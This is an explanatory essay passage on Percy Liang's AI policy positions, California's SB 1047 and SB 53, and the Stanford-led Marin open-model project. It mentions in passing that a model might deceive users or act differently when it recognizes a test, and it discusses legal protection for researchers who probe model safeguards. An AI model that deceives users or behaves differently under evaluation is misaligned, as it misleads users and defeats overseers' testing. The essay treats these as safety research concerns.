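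The closest evidence of Liang's position on SB 1047 is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a paper dated September 24, 2024, when the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision. Liang was one of its 17 authors, along with Bommasani, Arora, Li and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor whose name is first on the veto letter. The paper mentions the bill only as an example of how much experts disagreed. It says evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy."

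They did not define "highly committal." A ban on releasing certain models would presumably qualify, but a duty to publish a safety plan probably would not. On that reading, the principle counts against the strictest part of SB 1047 but not against much of the rest. They also doubted the training-compute thresholds in existing American and European rules, saying no solid evidence supported the numbers. But they favored greater transparency, reports of incidents such as stolen weights, and possibly a public register of capable models.

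The paper therefore suggests that Liang had reservations about parts of the bill, but it doesn't show that he wanted a veto. Although its timing made it easy to read as an argument for one, the 17 people who wrote it could have agreed on a principle and still disagreed about the bill.

The paper goes further on severe risks than anything Liang is known to have said on his own. It anticipates much more powerful and risky models in the near future and calls for early-warning systems that would give society time to respond before an AI system caused devastating harm.

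Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

### Can a demand for evidence delay it?

The main critique came in February 2025 from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accepted the use of evidence but argued that much of the evidence about AI belongs to the companies that lawmakers want to regulate, and that a government that waits for proof may never get it. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used calls for more research to delay action. They added that past experience can also reassure people wrongly, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

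Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence with only a modest burden. They list 15 such measures, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI safety.

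They also defend thresholds based on computing power for this kind of rule. They argue that if a threshold is slightly wrong, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, which is a very small burden compared with the risks of AI.

The September 2024 paper ends with four milestones, including a list of AI risks and a plan matching policies to conditions in society. Casper and colleagues criticized the milestones as too vague to act on and said existing work had arguably met some of them already. They also pointed out that five of the 17 authors, including Liang, had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A general disclaimer added in October 2024 did not name the companies.

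All 17 authors, joined by three others, returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025. This time they acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction. They said policymakers should not stand idle while evidence was lacking, and recommended that governments:

- encourage developers and trusted outsiders to test models before release;
- require large AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices and test results;
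- monitor the harm models cause after release, using incident reports;
- protect researchers who test models in good faith from lawsuits and account bans.

The last item would make a practical difference because researchers who try to get past a model's safeguards usually break the company's terms of service, even when their purpose is to measure how easily criminals could do the same. The article also disclosed Liang's ties to Together AI, Simile AI, Arell AI and Virtue AI.

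This answers most of the critique. Liang and his co-authors now supported compulsory disclosure as a way to produce evidence, which is the central demand of Casper and colleagues. But they wanted governments to "incentivize" testing and did not say governments should require it, so a company that declines to test may have no results to disclose.

They also did not say how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. They suggested that researchers work out in advance which findings should trigger which responses, as governments do for natural disasters, but left this to future work. Until someone does it, "high evidentiary standard" has no definite meaning. This matters most for sudden harms, because the first strong evidence might be the disaster itself.

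### From the California report to SB 53

After the veto, California tried a lighter approach. Newsom had asked for recommendations from experts led by Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Liang was a senior advisor on their report, published in June 2025. It favored transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and did not endorse or oppose particular bills.

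Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on it. A California State Assembly committee tied several amendments to the report. One of them would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, without requiring them to be able to. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law. The two compare as follows:

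| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOPs and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ FLOPs |
| Developers covered | All developers of covered models | Some duties for all; the heaviest only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write before training; publish an edited version | Large developers publish and follow one |
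| Before release | Test for critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down models it controls | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Companies renting out large computing clusters | Must identify customers able to train a covered model | No such duty |
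| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In Casper and colleagues' terms, SB 53 consists almost entirely of process rules.

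The main change for open developers is that SB 53 contains no general ban on risky releases and imposes no duty of care over what strangers do with a modified model. This avoids much of the problem that Liang and his co-authors described in 2023. But a company can publish an alarming assessment, release the weights the next day and still comply, provided it has followed its own safety plan. SB 53's fines are also much smaller. Under SB 1047, a developer could have been fined $10 million for a first violation involving a model with $100 million in computing costs, though only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

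SB 53's revenue test exempts smaller open developers, such as university projects and startups, from the law's heaviest duties. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a company can earn little and still release a very capable model. The law also keeps the kind of computing threshold that Liang and his co-authors had questioned. It is still the law closest to the views in his joint papers, though he does not appear to have endorsed it publicly.

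### Restricting open weights in 2026

By 2026, Americans were debating whether the government should restrict open-weight models directly. Liang does not appear to have said publicly whether he would support any of the proposed restrictions. Together AI signed Microsoft's July letter and James Landay criticized weights-only releases in August, but neither spoke for Liang.

Liang and his co-authors offered a method for deciding in their two earlier papers on evidence-based policy, but they didn't say what finding would justify keeping a model's weights from the public. AI-assisted cyberattacks are rising and open models are only months behind closed ones, so lawmakers may have to decide before researchers agree on what finding would be enough. Liang's most specific guidance is still his 2022 proposal to require a model to meet a safety standard before its developer offers it to everyone.

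## What has the Marin project shown about building AI in the open?

Liang and David Hall started Marin at Stanford in 2024 to match Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with a model whose training data and code were public too. They also wanted to do the research itself in public. Two years later, Marin has ten full-time staff and has trained a model with 535 billion parameters (weights). The project has shown that a small team can train competent models in the open and forecast its results accurately, but it has produced much less evidence about safety.

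### How an experiment works

Marin runs its research much like an open-source software project. Someone with an idea opens a public issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and writes down what they expect the experiment to show. They submit the code, and others review it before the experiment starts. Anyone can then watch the measurements on live charts. The issue stays online whether or not the idea works, which makes it harder to report only the successes.

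In 2025, Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model by scaling up the recipe for its earlier 8B model. The team opened issue 1295 for the run and tracked the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss should fall fairly smoothly, but it kept jumping. Some outsiders who saw the charts told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable.

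According to Marin's retrospective on the model, the team first tried to control spikes in the loss by limiting how far the weights could change in one step and skipping steps that looked dangerous. This reduced the spikes but didn't stop them, and after 80,000 steps they became unavoidable. The team then tried reconstructing the recent history of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and separately tried switching to a different optimizer. Each attempt had its own issue, and both failed. In issue 1395, the team tried QK-Norm, a change to the model's design that keeps some of its internal numbers from growing too large. The loss rose at first, but it recovered after about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and stopped spiking.

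Later the team found that it had accidentally trained the model on test questions, a mistake that a closed developer could have fixed without telling anyone. The model had scored about 22 points below its weakest rival on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The training data included questions from that test, but in a different format from the one the testing software used. Contamination normally raises a score, but here it seems to have made the model assign such a low probability to the software's format that the score fell. The team went back to an earlier copy of the model and repeated the last phase of training with cleaner data and better shuffling. The score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%.

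These records are more useful as a history than as a controlled experiment. The team changed the data, settings and hardware as it went along, so it is often unclear which changes helped. The evidence for QK-Norm is stronger, because the spikes disappeared after the switch to it and two other remedies had just failed.

### The first two models

Marin 8B met Liang and Hall's goal of performing about as well as Llama 3.1 8B. Hall writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that it matched or beat Llama on 16 of 19 tests, and the scores in Marin's retrospective on the 8B model confirm this, with 14 wins, two ties and three losses. Some of the wins were tiny, such as 74.5% to 74.4% on one test of common sense, and two of the tests count twice because the team ran them in two versions. Marin also warns that questions from many of these tests appear in the training data of both models.

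Marin 8B did less well as an assistant. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 43.8 on ten tests, compared with 50.0 for Tulu, a version of Llama also trained to follow instructions.

Marin's 32B model averaged 65.2% on its 19 tests, two points above OLMo 2 32B, previously the best fully open model, and level with Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B scored three points higher than Marin. A much smaller Nvidia model also did better, largely because of its math and programming scores. But Marin built its model with very few people. On most days one person kept the training run going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

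### Forecasting a model before training it

After the 32B run, the team worked on making its results predictable. It used scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to small training runs and then use to estimate how a larger one will turn out. A typical scaling law is

loss = E + A / C^α

where C is the amount of computing. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs.

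Marin's Delphi project, published in May 2026, is a set of models for fitting and testing such a law. The team trained models of different sizes on fixed computing budgets, starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. It then published a forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model with a budget of 10²³ FLOPs. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and took 1/300 of the computing used for the run itself.

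Small errors in predicting loss matter more than they seem to, because loss falls slowly as computing increases. If ten times as much computing lowered the loss by 5%, a 1% error would be equivalent to using almost 60% more computing, and a 0.2% error to using about 9% more. Under that assumption, Delphi's forecast was very good, and one that is 1% off is only fairly good.

Marin next applied its methods to a mixture of experts. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts has many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so the model can store more without a matching rise in computation. In *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, Wojdyla (2026) gives this as Marin's reason for choosing the design, but notes that moving data between chips uses up some of the gain.

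The model in the first large test had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Liang (2026) wrote in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, "We want to know it'll be good before we even start training." The team predicted a loss of 2.252. The newsletter that carried Liang's post reported that the actual loss was lower than predicted, and Hall puts it within 1% of the prediction, so it was probably between 2.23 and 2.25. The new recipe was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's, but the actual gain on Google's chips was 3.6 times.

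| Run | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Final loss against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi's largest model | 25 billion | 25 billion | 0.6 trillion | Within 0.2% |
| First large mixture of experts | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | Within 1% |
| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | Within 1% |
| 535B-A23B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | Apparently not yet announced |

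Publishing a forecast in advance makes it credible, because the team can't adjust it afterward to fit the result. Companies may forecast their own runs just as well, but outsiders can't check.

### The 535B run

Marin launched its largest training run in August 2026. The model, 535B-A23B, has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any given token. In each layer, the router chooses eight of 384 experts for each token, and two more experts process every token. Wojdyla calculates that the weights and the other numbers needed to train them take up almost 8 tebibytes of memory. An Nvidia chip he uses as an example holds 185 gibibytes, so storing the model during training would take more than 40 such chips.

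The Marin team had 768 Nvidia GB200s and wanted to produce the best model it could by December. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Dial (2026) explains that the team avoided risky designs because a failed run would have been so costly. It spent the month before the launch looking for unexpected faults. In one small test, raising one component's learning rate by 20% made the largest jump in its updates, relative to the typical update, about ten times as big. Companies rarely publish details like this, though they could help another team avoid a failed run.

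The forecast was a score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the team based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller. Hall reported in early September that training was going "almost boringly well." Pretraining, the main training phase, in which the model learns to predict text, ended on November 5, almost four weeks ahead of schedule.

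As of early December 2026, Marin does not appear to have released the finished model, published evaluations of it, or announced how its final score compared with the forecast. Even a good score would be a weaker test than the Delphi result, because the team planned to keep improving the model during training, and so treated the forecast as a minimum. It did change the data partway through. If the model beats the forecast, the scaling law may have been accurate, or the improvements may have made up for the law's errors.

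The run was small by the standards of frontier companies. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the total was about 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The same formula gives 1.2 × 10²³ for Snowball, which matches Dial's figure. The 535B run used about one fortieth of SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ and one fifteenth of the computing Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. It used only about twice as much computing as Marin's 32B run, although the model has almost 17 times as many parameters.

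### Who pays for Marin

Marin has always depended on donations. Google supplied the chips for the 8B and 32B models, but some of the chips for the 32B run were spare capacity that Google could take back at any time. When that capacity ran short, the team had to move the run to different machines.

In 2025 Marin joined Open Athena, a nonprofit that aims to give universities access to frontier AI. Its founders are David Siegel, Jeff Hammerbacher, Mike Abbott and Jared Crooks. Marin had one full-time employee when it joined and now has ten, all on Open Athena's payroll. The computing for the 535B run came from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. Hall says the grant covers the coming year.

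A few wealthy donors can decide whether Marin trains another large model, which is in tension with Liang's argument that openness keeps power from concentrating. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells more chips when more organizations train models. Nothing in Marin's published account suggests that a donor has influenced its research, and donors can't take back the code, data and weights already released. Marin has also trained models on both Google's and Nvidia's chips, which makes it less dependent on either company. But the project has spread knowledge more than power. A university can study the 535B recipe and repeat the small experiments behind it, but very few could afford to train the model.

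Outsiders have also been slow to take part. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) writes that Snowball, released in October 2026, was the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. They included two people from Berkeley and one from a German supercomputing center. Discussion was open from the start, but insiders did most of the work for about two years.

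The Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht thinks computing power is the main obstacle for all open AI projects. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) describes Marin and AI2, the only two he knows of that are committed to fully open development, as "heroic, but vastly under-resourced." He suggests that many organizations donate and share idle computers. That would reduce the dependence on any one donor, but somebody would still have to organize the sharing.

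### How far behind the frontier is it?

Marin's models are not at the frontier yet, although Liang called his invited talk at ICLR in April 2026 "Marin: Open Development of Frontier AI." Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. It is further behind the most capable models of any size, because it is fairly small and the best closed models are ahead of the open ones.

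Snowball is still a clear advance for Marin. It beat the 32B model on the tests Marin used when it launched that model, with about a tenth of the computing. It also performs about as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Across all of Marin's chosen tests, Snowball's average rank among comparable models was 8.13 and gpt-oss's was 8.93 (lower is better), but the difference is not statistically significant. Marin's evaluation policy is public, so anyone can check how it made the comparison.

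A model a year behind the frontier can still be useful for safety research, particularly when its whole history is public. Marin made more than 100 versions of Snowball after pretraining and recorded the data, code and decisions behind each one. A researcher who found that the final model deceived users, for example, could test the earlier versions to see when the behavior began and then look at the data from that stage. Researchers can't do this when a developer releases only the final weights.

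Marin's forecasting could also help developers prepare safeguards before they train a model with a dangerous skill. The Delphi team already forecasts scores on three tests of knowledge, programming and math. It first predicts how much probability a model will give to the right answers, then converts that into a test score. This matters because the probabilities can improve in small models that still score no better than chance. The same method might give early warning of a dangerous skill, but Marin does not appear to have tried it on one. A forecast of average loss can't give that warning, since it doesn't show which skills a model will have.

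Findings about the behavior of smaller models may not hold for stronger ones. In Marin's own training runs, a recipe that was stable at 8 billion parameters, and in a trial at 70 billion, broke down at 32 billion. Some of the behavior that most worries safety researchers, such as acting differently when a model recognizes a test, may be rare or absent in a model like Snowball. Lessons about faulty data and unstable training are more likely to apply to highly capable models than lessons about behavior.

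### Misuse testing and release decisions

Marin publishes far more about how it trains its models than about how people might misuse them. It does not appear to have published any misuse tests, or any rule for deciding whether a model is safe to release. It does disclose that Delphi's largest model has had no safety training and is meant for research. Thinking Machines, by contrast, has described how it approaches safety testing for its open-weight models, and is studying whether developers can remove dangerous abilities from a model without making it less capable in general.

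The omission probably did little harm with Marin's early models. Criminals could already download better ones, so the marginal risk was low. That argument gets weaker as Marin approaches its goal of matching the best models, and the 535B model's training data include programming, science and examples of AI agents at work. The platform also supports biology research, including MarinDNA, a model that is competitive with a DNA model 40 times its size and took about 1,980 times less computing to train. MarinDNA is a tool for studying genetic variants, not a weapon, but critics of open releases particularly want to see tests in biology.

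Marin would be a natural place to try the safety standard for public release that Liang and his co-authors proposed in 2022, and it would not have to give up open development. Withholding Alpaca's weights would have achieved little, because anyone could cheaply copy that model from its published recipe. Copying the 535B model, however, would take hundreds of advanced chips for more than two months. Marin could therefore publish everything about how it made the model but withhold the weights until it had tested the model for misuse, which would still keep the model from nearly everyone in the meantime.
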